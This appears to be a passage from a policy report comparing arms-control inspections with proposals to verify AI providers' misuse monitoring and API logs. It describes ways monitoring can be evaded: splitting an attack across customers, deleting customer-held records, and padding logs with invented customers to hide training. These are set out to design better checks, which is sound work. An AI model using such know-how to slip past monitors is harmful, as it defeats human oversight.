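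### When the suspect holds the evidence

Customer-held evidence works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's API key, the bank has good reason to investigate. The same is broadly true if one of its employees misuses the model or an AI agent exceeds its instructions. The bank also knows things that Anthropic does not, such as whether it hired a firm to test its defences that week.

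It works badly when the customer is the wrongdoer. The studio that ran the fake dating apps would have received an alert about its own fraud. It could have marked the case as a false alarm, deleted the records and opened accounts elsewhere. Both providers limit who can use these arrangements, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page where customers request access, says Anthropic confirms eligibility first. These limits probably keep out most mass-produced fake accounts, but they would be less effective against a real company that has a harmful project or resells access to people it has not checked.

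The provider's real-time classifiers still block individual requests, and it can close an account based on an alert. Anthropic states that its usage policy and enforcement systems apply to all traffic even under the temporary ZDR arrangement. But closing an account requires much less evidence than establishing what happened. If victims or the police later want to know what the customer did, the provider may have only a category, a severity level and a date.

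OpenAI can move a suspicious customer to Safety Retention, but this captures only what the customer does after the written notice. That would make it difficult to run a covert investigation like Anthropic's into the 2025 espionage campaign.

The provider could partly remedy this by keeping a hash of each record it writes to the customer's storage. The hash would not reveal the conversation, but an inspector could later use it to check that the customer had not edited the text. A hash with no matching record would show that a record was missing. Hashes cannot restore deleted records, so the customer would also need storage that blocks deletion for the full 30 days, which cloud companies already sell. A rule could then treat a missing record as a breach by the customer, much as arms-control bodies can treat a refusal to cooperate as a warning sign.

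Because customers review the flags, Anthropic learns from their reports which ones were correct. An honest but busy security team may dismiss a real case, and a guilty customer will. If Anthropic declared a false-positive rate based on those reports, an inspector would have to check a sample of them with the customers and would need permission to read the conversations.

### Misuse spread over several customers

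EFS can plausibly connect activity across accounts that belong to one customer, since their records are stored together. Connecting activity across different customers is harder because no single party holds all the conversations.

A monitor that scans each customer's records separately can miss an attack spread across several customers. Suppose the monitor raises an alert when it detects five suspicious steps, and an attacker divides a ten-step plan evenly among five customers' systems. Each customer's records then contain only two steps, so the monitor never raises an alert, although one that could read all the records together would find all ten. Real monitors do not simply count steps, but they have the same difficulty when each set of records contains too little evidence.

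Many companies build products on the same few models, so the attacker could spread requests across those products instead of using five corporate accounts. One person could ask a tutoring app about chemistry, a coding assistant about laboratory software and a research tool about suppliers, and each company would see a fairly ordinary user.

Neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement describes a way to compare stored conversations from different customers. The providers can still compare alerts, as well as the account and payment details that exposed many of the copying campaigns. But alerts help only if at least one customer's traffic triggered one, and payment details identify the companies that built the apps, not the person using them.

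OpenAI's safety identifiers might fill part of this gap. If two companies applied the same hash function to the same email address, the identifiers would match, and OpenAI could tell that one person was using both products. The identifiers wouldn't match if the companies used different methods or the person used two addresses. Matching identifiers would also let OpenAI track innocent people across products, which many of its customers' users would dislike.

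The software could also compute a fingerprint of each suspicious pattern inside the customer's storage and send only the fingerprint to a central system, which would look for matches. An exact fingerprint would miss reworded requests, while a looser one based on meaning would catch more of them but reveal more about what the customer was doing. Finding coordinated accounts was easier with Clio because Anthropic held all the conversations the tool analysed.

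### What the companies have shown so far

EFS is further along than OpenAI's system in that any eligible customer can apply to use it. The November release is a public beta, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). It works through Anthropic's own platform, the AWS version of that platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. In September, Anthropic had also promised support for Microsoft Foundry, which was still to come. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS during private testing, according to Abdullahi.

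OpenAI's two systems are still limited to small groups of customers. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, noted in late November that OpenAI had not disclosed Private Inference's technical details, testers, launch date or price. OpenAI was still acquiring the computing capacity to expand it.

These releases show that companies can store the records themselves and receive alerts, but not how much misuse the alerts catch. Large customers praised EFS in Anthropic's announcement, mostly for giving them control over their data. A bank can judge that more easily than whether the monitor would notice a patient attacker. The published tests of Anthropic's classifiers covered a system that screened individual exchanges, so their results do not apply to a scan of a month's records.

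An inspector could test detection without reading any real customer's data. With the knowledge of a few of the provider's senior staff, the inspector would open an ordinary business account and have testers carry out a scripted attack over several weeks. The script would follow the steps of a harmful plan but use harmless targets and contain no dangerous information. The inspector could then compare the alerts with the script, record how long each alert took to arrive and check whether the stored records were complete. A second test could divide the same script among several accounts that appeared to belong to unrelated companies. The provider would have to keep the monitoring team from learning which accounts were involved, because the team might otherwise watch them more closely.

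## What arms-control inspections have found and missed

A nuclear plant keeps its own accounts, much as an AI provider keeps its own logs. IAEA inspectors check those accounts against evidence that is harder to fake, such as the weight of a container or the dust on a wall. The inspectors have a fairly good record with material that states declared. The best-known failures mostly involved sites inspectors did not know about, or findings governments did not act on.

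### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state first declares its material and the design of its plants. Inspectors then visit each plant to check that it matches the declared design and to choose where to take measurements.

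The operator then keeps accounts of everything that enters, leaves or stays. Inspectors compare these accounts with the state's reports and with the material itself. Reactor fuel comes in assemblies, bundles of rods that inspectors can count one by one. Because a cheat could put a dummy assembly in place of a real one, they also measure the radiation from some of them. Powders, liquids and gases are harder to account for because every measurement has some error. Inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

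MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

A shortfall in a plant's material balance may mean that someone has taken material or only that the measurements were slightly off. Suppose a large plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 260 kg would have to disappear for them to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss from the balance alone. At a plant that handles 100 kg a year with the same percentage error, about 3 kg would have to disappear. Inspectors at large plants therefore draw up balances more often and rely more on other tools.

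Seals and cameras are among the most important tools nuclear inspectors have. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge", and once it is lost, inspectors have to re-establish what is there. They also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can find microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium and determine their composition. Removing every particle from a building is difficult.

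The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes how a state might try to defeat nuclear safeguards. It could falsify records, tamper with cameras, obstruct inspectors, or hide a theft within the expected measurement error. It could also borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors can counter this by visiting both plants at the same time.

### Significant quantities and detection times

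The IAEA plans inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon parts, and its usual goals for detection time roughly match those estimates.

| Material | One significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Usual detection goal |
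|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| High-enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

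At each plant, inspectors use these figures to try to establish that no significant quantity has gone missing, whether all at once or in small amounts over the accounting period. Without such a threshold, every missing gram would be a potential violation.

The goals leave gaps. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have weapon parts before the next one. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the pessimistic assumptions behind the conversion times: the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the process and has built the rest of the weapon. A state starting from nothing would take much longer. The quantities are also open to dispute. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity, although the IAEA's figure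 allows for losses in manufacture.

IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility. The IAEA drew conclusions for 179 states. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. It expects its workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

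### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha to check the fuel for its research reactors. They found the fuel where Iraq had said it was. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, and at sites it had not declared.

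After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons programme and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq still tried to hide equipment. In June 1991, inspectors acting on foreign intelligence photographed trucks carrying large magnetic devices away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The devices were parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used them to make material for the Hiroshima bomb, and most experts had thought they were obsolete.

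After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also prepared to extract high-enriched uranium from the fuel that inspectors did check, quickly enough to make a bomb between inspections. The war interrupted this work, and Iraq did not admit to the plan until 1995. Accurate accounts of the fuel would not have prevented the plan, since the fuel was still in place when inspectors visited in November 1990.

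The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to a state's agreement. States that accept it also declare more of their activities, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for buildings on a site they are already inspecting. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the changes since 1991 are the most significant in the system's history and altered its basic approach to verification.

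The IAEA now studies each state as a whole and works out how the state could obtain material for a weapon, without judging whether it intends to. If a state has accepted the Additional Protocol and the IAEA finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity in the country, the IAEA can inspect some plants less often. States therefore benefit from being open, but the conclusion that nothing is hidden remains a judgement, because inspectors can't measure the contents of a plant they haven't found.

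### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples from the plant, and laboratories estimated the plutonium's age.

The method relies on the decay of plutonium-241 into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so nearly 5% of it decays in the first year. The ratio of americium to plutonium therefore shows roughly when someone last separated the material. North Korea's samples indicated at least three separations between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste supposedly left over from separating it.

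Within months, inspectors had used a few samples to show that North Korea's official declaration was false, which was a considerable success. But the samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea was hiding waste at two other sites, where measurements might have settled the question. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect both sites, and North Korea refused.

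### Iran and the loss of continuity

An Iranian opposition group drew public attention to an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Outside information also helped inspectors at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran associated with Iran's weapons research. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that the IAEA used the institute's satellite images to request access, which it received in June 2004. By then Iran had cleaned the site so thoroughly that inspectors could not take environmental samples. The IAEA (2025) eventually concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations.

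Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges for enriching uranium. They could still check the uranium Iran had declared. Those checks largely ended in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, although weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90%. In July, the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency aimed to detect the diversion of even one significant quantity within a month. By November, the agency had lost continuity of knowledge at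 the damaged sites, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

Some inspections resumed in late 2025, at the Bushehr power plant and several undamaged facilities in Tehran. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in September on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, but Iran ended that agreement in November. The inspections stopped after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

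The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) shows how little inspectors could establish in Iran. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. Thirteen of the facilities had escaped damage in the 2025 attacks, but inspectors had visited only Bushehr during the period the report covered. They did not know the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium stockpile. They also did not know exactly where one enrichment plant was, because Iran had told them about it only the day before the first attacks. Commercial satellite images showed vehicles moving around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

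Later that month the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, insisted that inspections were "going to happen", according to the South China Morning Post's *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA* (2026). Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September but had no access elsewhere, and on 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Bushehr is a power station that runs on low-enriched fuel, so inspectors could learn nothing there about the 440.9 kg.

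Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while it faces further attacks. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand access to threatened or attacked sites unless it condemned the strikes, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). He also said that Iran builds underground to protect its facilities, not to hide them. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that Iran cannot suspend its obligations. Both positions have some force, because the threat of bombing is a reason to keep the location of uranium secret, but a state that wanted to build a weapon would also give that reason.

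### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under much narrower rules. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's observation.

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a similar-looking stage. American inspectors therefore lived next to the factory and watched its gate around the clock for 13 years. They could check any vehicle large enough to carry such a missile. They also X-rayed missiles inside their canisters and could have a few canisters opened each year. They did not need to enter the production halls, because a finished missile had to come out through the gate. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the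 same at a plant in Utah.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year: ten at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight at other sites. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and gave each missile an identifying number. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors could still count them.

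Even a small sample can discourage cheating if the hosts don't know what the inspectors will choose. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared. Ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one, and twenty checks, over two years, an 88% chance.

Inspections under the New START treaty depended on both the United States and Russia wanting them to continue. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

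### Managed access at chemical plants

Chemical weapons are harder to inspect for because many of the ingredients and much of the equipment used to make them also have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out inspections. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of them in the United States in July 2023. It also inspects civilian chemical plants, whose owners worry about their trade secrets.

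The convention deals with this through *managed access*, rules that let a site protect unrelated secrets while answering the inspector's question. During a challenge inspection, which one state can request if it suspects another of a violation, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask that chemical analysis show only whether specified chemicals are present. It can limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which the inspectors choose. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

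The last method works better when inspectors can choose more rooms. If a site has 40 similar rooms and two contain something illegal, inspectors who choose five at random have a 24% chance of entering at least one of them. If they choose 20, the chance is 76%. Managed access can protect secrets while keeping an inspection useful, but a host can make the inspection nearly useless by negotiating the number of rooms down far enough.

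Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state cannot legally refuse a challenge inspection, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. Inspectors need to give only 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, but the host then has up to 108 hours to let them into the disputed site. That may be long enough to remove documents or small equipment, though probably not every chemical trace. National laws can also limit inspections. In the United States, the law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

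In the convention's first 28 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. A government that accuses another may have to reveal how it got its information, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. The procedure may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. States agree to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but nobody checks it, and many states do not submit any. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

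The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it by employing tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

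It isn't clear that inspectors would have done much better. A small sample of a pathogen can grow into a large stock in days or weeks, so inspectors have no set quantity to look for, as they do with 8 kg of plutonium. The same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. States spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would endanger commercial secrets and defensive research. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make a large programme harder to hide, and the Soviet programme is their best example because of its size.

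### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests in 1963. They could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on the seismometers of the time. The United States wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

American negotiators had once asked for 20 inspections a year but had come down to seven by early 1963. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. He believed an American negotiator had indicated that this would be enough, but the negotiator denied it. Khrushchev feared that inspections would be used for spying. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few.

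Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have allowed inspectors to check every suspicious tremor. If there were 50 a year (an illustrative figure), three inspections would cover 6% of them and seven would cover 14%. Inspectors would choose the most suspicious ones, so either number would have deterred cheating more than these percentages suggest. The countries had also not agreed on what an inspection involved, including how large an area inspectors could search. One inspection of a wide area with good equipment might have been worth several restricted ones.

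The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to check for underground nuclear tests, so in 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. The two countries then conducted over a thousand more tests underground. Seismology later improved so much that the dispute over inspections lost most of its technical basis. The monitoring network built for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is still not in force, detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

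### What the successes had in common

The agreements gave inspectors very different things to count and different rights to look beyond the declared sites.

| Agreement | What inspectors checked | Right to look beyond declared sites |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Missiles, launchers and their bases | None |
| New START | Missiles, bombers and warheads | None |
| NPT | Nuclear material and plants | Special inspections; wider access under the Additional Protocol |
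| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons stocks and chemical plants | Challenge inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | None |

The missile treaties worked for years without a right to search undeclared sites because missiles are large and need bases that satellites can find. Each country knew roughly where to look from its own intelligence, and inspectors then checked what satellites could not see, such as the number of warheads on a missile. In Iraq and Iran, outsiders provided some of the best leads, which an inspectorate that received only the declarations would have missed.

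The slow pace of change also helped inspectors. An enrichment plant takes years to build, and a missile force changes little between data exchanges, so a few visits a year could keep the information reasonably current. Inspectors had more difficulty when material could be moved quickly or a site could be cleaned before they arrived.

South Africa shows how much inspectors can achieve when the government cooperates. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Inspectors had to establish that its declaration of nuclear material included everything it had ever made. They spent about two years comparing the declaration with the enrichment plant's old operating records, interviewed staff and visited former weapons sites. In 1993 they reported no sign that the declaration was incomplete. They could check old records from several parts of the programme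 against one another, and the new government wanted them to succeed, whereas North Korea had similar records but refused to open them.

### When detection was not enough

Inspectors failed to detect Iraq's undeclared programme before 1991. They did detect that North Korea's declaration was false, but this did not stop the country from developing a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, but the council imposed no sanctions. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. The agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA still monitors the country from a distance, and its assessment was that the reactor at Yongbyon was probably still running (UN News, 2025).

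The delay was longer with Iran. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, over questions that had been open for more than six years. The board is supposed to report such findings to the Security Council, but it put this off at meeting after meeting to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The four governments argue that the delay achieved nothing. A defender of the delay could answer that a referral was also unlikely to restore access, since Iran was already under attack and under sanctions.

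The IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, the first such report in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto penalties in the Security Council. FDD, a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, did not expect them to support any penalties (*IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026).

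Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. But in 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, against the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

A country can respond to a violation of a bilateral treaty without a vote, but it often has few options short of leaving. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. It relied on its own intelligence, since the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Russia denied the accusation. The United States withdrew in 2019, which freed both countries to build the missiles the treaty had banned.

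Governments can also act against inspectors' evidence. In March 2003, after three months of inspections, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, which claimed that Iraq had done so, invaded less than two weeks later. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

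## Proposals to inspect AI on the nuclear model

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An international authority would inspect projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how developers deployed the results. They suggested tracking computing power and energy use. They thought individual countries should decide what an AI is allowed to say.

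That leaves little use for API logs, which mostly record what people asked and what the AI answered. Later proposals specify in more detail who would inspect whom and what inspectors would look for. Most also focus on chips and training, although a few would include records of how people use the models.

### Checking chips and training runs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres that exceed agreed limits. Governments can use five of them without permission from the country they suspect. They can study satellite images, energy use, customs records and financial transactions, and they can encourage whistleblowers. With permission, inspectors could also visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two methods depend on chip makers, who would have to build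 chips that report their location or signal a forbidden use.

At a data centre, inspectors would compare the chips' identity numbers with a declared list and read the chips' own activity logs. From these logs they could tell whether a chip had run only licensed code, but not what a customer had asked a model to do. At a developer's offices, inspectors could review code, read training records and interview staff. Wasil and colleagues also describe ways a country might cheat, such as building data centres underground, altering logs, or finishing a model at an organisation that had never registered as an AI developer. They leave the detection of unauthorised deployment, where API logs would be most useful, to future work.

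Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances in AI. It would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research, but people could keep using current AI applications that are safe. Inspectors would have more reason to examine chips than customers' prompts.

*Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, proposes a narrower bargain. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, so that neither surprised the other, but would not have to stop them. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories, and would ask for managed access if the evidence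 suggested a breach.

Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests drawing inspectors from Australia, because it has no frontier AI company to favour and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. Australia also has relevant experience, since it hosts 21 stations of the network that detects nuclear tests. The article concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. The argument about secrets is also weaker for API logs than for training records, because an inspector who read the prompts of foreign banks, law firms and mining companies could learn things valuable to their Australian competitors.

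### Adapting the IAEA's own tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and discusses three of them in detail. She takes no position on whether AI needs an agency like the IAEA.

She considers a database of public information the most feasible option. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. An independent research group could build a similar database for AI without permission from any company or government.

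Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, or report more often. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities and risks, and could add known cases of misuse or safety test results.

The third tool is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant lists all its material by type, quantity, form and location. A data centre could likewise list its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and submit the list confidentially. Krawec thinks the idea is sound but would be hard to carry out soon, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

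Her ratings fall as the tools require more from the companies. The public database would be easy to build partly because it would contain nothing the companies want to hide. It could still help expose misuse, since outside investigators exposed some of the campaigns in the providers' threat reports by looking at what the users had published.

API logs would fit most naturally into voluntary reporting, but the companies would then choose what to report, as they do now. The IAEA reduces this problem by comparing a state's reports with the agency's own inspections and with public information. Krawec recommends the same for AI. An inspector might compare the number of banned accounts a provider declares with a sample from its logs, then look for campaigns that outsiders found but the provider did not mention.

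### Continuous monitoring and resident inspectors

Researchers at a two-day event held by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University used data on past treaties to design an AI inspectorate. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time.

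The paper concludes that a treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate. The practical argument for this is convincing. If 50 countries all inspected each other, there would be 1,225 pairs to organise, and a government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. The numbers alone don't show that an inspectorate works better, because they only record what negotiators chose, and more than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no inspectorate of their own.

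The proposed organisation would deal with industry as the OPCW does and, like the nuclear test-ban network, rely on remote monitoring. It would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and "cloud API patterns", along with any data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when the data looked unusual or a member state asked. Some unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to make an accusation. The automatic trigger is a response to the disuse of challenge inspections for chemical weapons, which no state requested in 28 years.

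Automatic triggers would need careful calibration. If the organisation monitored 200 data centres and 1% of innocent weeks looked unusual, inspectors would make about 104 unnecessary visits a year. By comparison, New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to staff communications, work logs, code and computing records. They could question employees and use AI to search the records. The article argues that this "whole-lab inspection" could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, without new technology, because it relies on people and on monitoring systems that the companies already run.

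On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that is less committed to one design (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses how to turn goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For instance, a claim that a provider's monitors scored all API traffic in March could be compared with a log, so it would be easier to check than a promise to prevent misuse. The paper considers three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and stresses that the available methods differ in maturity and need further testing.

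The table compares the proposals that specify what inspectors would do.

| Proposal | Who would inspect whom | What they would examine | What would prompt a visit | Part played by API logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | An international authority; the most advanced AI projects | Systems, safety, security, computing power | A project passes a threshold | None stated |
| Wasil and colleagues | National or international inspectors; data centres, chip factories, developers | Chips and their logs, code, training records | A schedule, or suspicion | None; deployment left to later work |
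| Krawec, inventory lists | An international body; developers and data-centre operators | Declared hardware | Not specified | None |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A new treaty organisation; AI companies and data centres in member states | Power, chip exports, API patterns, company data | Unusual data, a state's request, or routine | One of the main continuous sources |
| AI Frontiers | The United States and China; each other's AI companies | Communications, work logs, code, computing records | None needed; inspectors stay on site | Customer logs not mentioned |
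| War on the Rocks | A joint US–Chinese secretariat; laboratories, cloud companies, large clusters | Large training runs and chip use | Evidence of a breach | None; its records concern chips |

### Tasks that API logs could do

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give API data the clearest role, but they don't say what a "pattern" would contain. It might be only the volume and timing of requests, which would reveal less about customers than their prompts would. They also expect some countries to use their own intelligence services to monitor cloud APIs, much as they use satellites to count missiles. This comparison is a little optimistic, because a satellite can photograph a missile base from outside, while API traffic is normally encrypted in transit. A government would need the provider's help or would have to break into someone's systems, and the customers whose traffic it collected might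 be foreign companies with no connection to the treaty.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that oversight should continue after a model's release and that a system can record which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took. Someone besides the developer would also hold these records. The records would help an inspector tell whether an AI agent had obeyed a planted instruction, and whether customers were using the version of a model that had passed its safety tests.

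API logs could also support whole-lab inspection. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors monitor how much computing power a company spends running models for its own purposes, since it might use its models to automate its research. Inspectors would have to separate the company's own use from its customers' use, and the obvious way is to count customers' requests in the API log.

The calculation would resemble a nuclear material balance. A chip that is answering a customer cannot use the same capacity to train a model, so an inspector could try to account for all the computation in a data centre:

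Unexplained computation = total computation − (declared training + customers' requests + declared internal use)

Baker and colleagues proposed a similar check based on measurements of the chips. The inspector would take the number of tokens customers used from the log and multiply it by the computation needed per token. That computation varies with the size of the model, the length of the conversation and how much earlier work the system can reuse, so the estimate would have a sizeable error.

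A data centre with 200,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would carry out about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in a month. If the estimate of customers' use were wrong by a tenth of that total, the error would be 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations, so the error could hide two such training runs. Large nuclear plants have the same difficulty accounting for plutonium.

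A company could also hide a training run by adding requests from invented customers to the log. An inspector could look for matching payments or ask a random sample of customers for their own records. Neither check would be conclusive if the company had set up the customers itself, as MiniMax's shell company shows AI developers can do.

This use of logs would require little customer text, because metadata such as token counts, times and account numbers would be enough for most of it. A provider may still have this metadata for customers with zero data retention. Finding people who misuse a model, however, often requires the text. A treaty that limited training could therefore justify access to metadata without giving inspectors any right to read conversations.

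### Why a request cannot go missing like uranium

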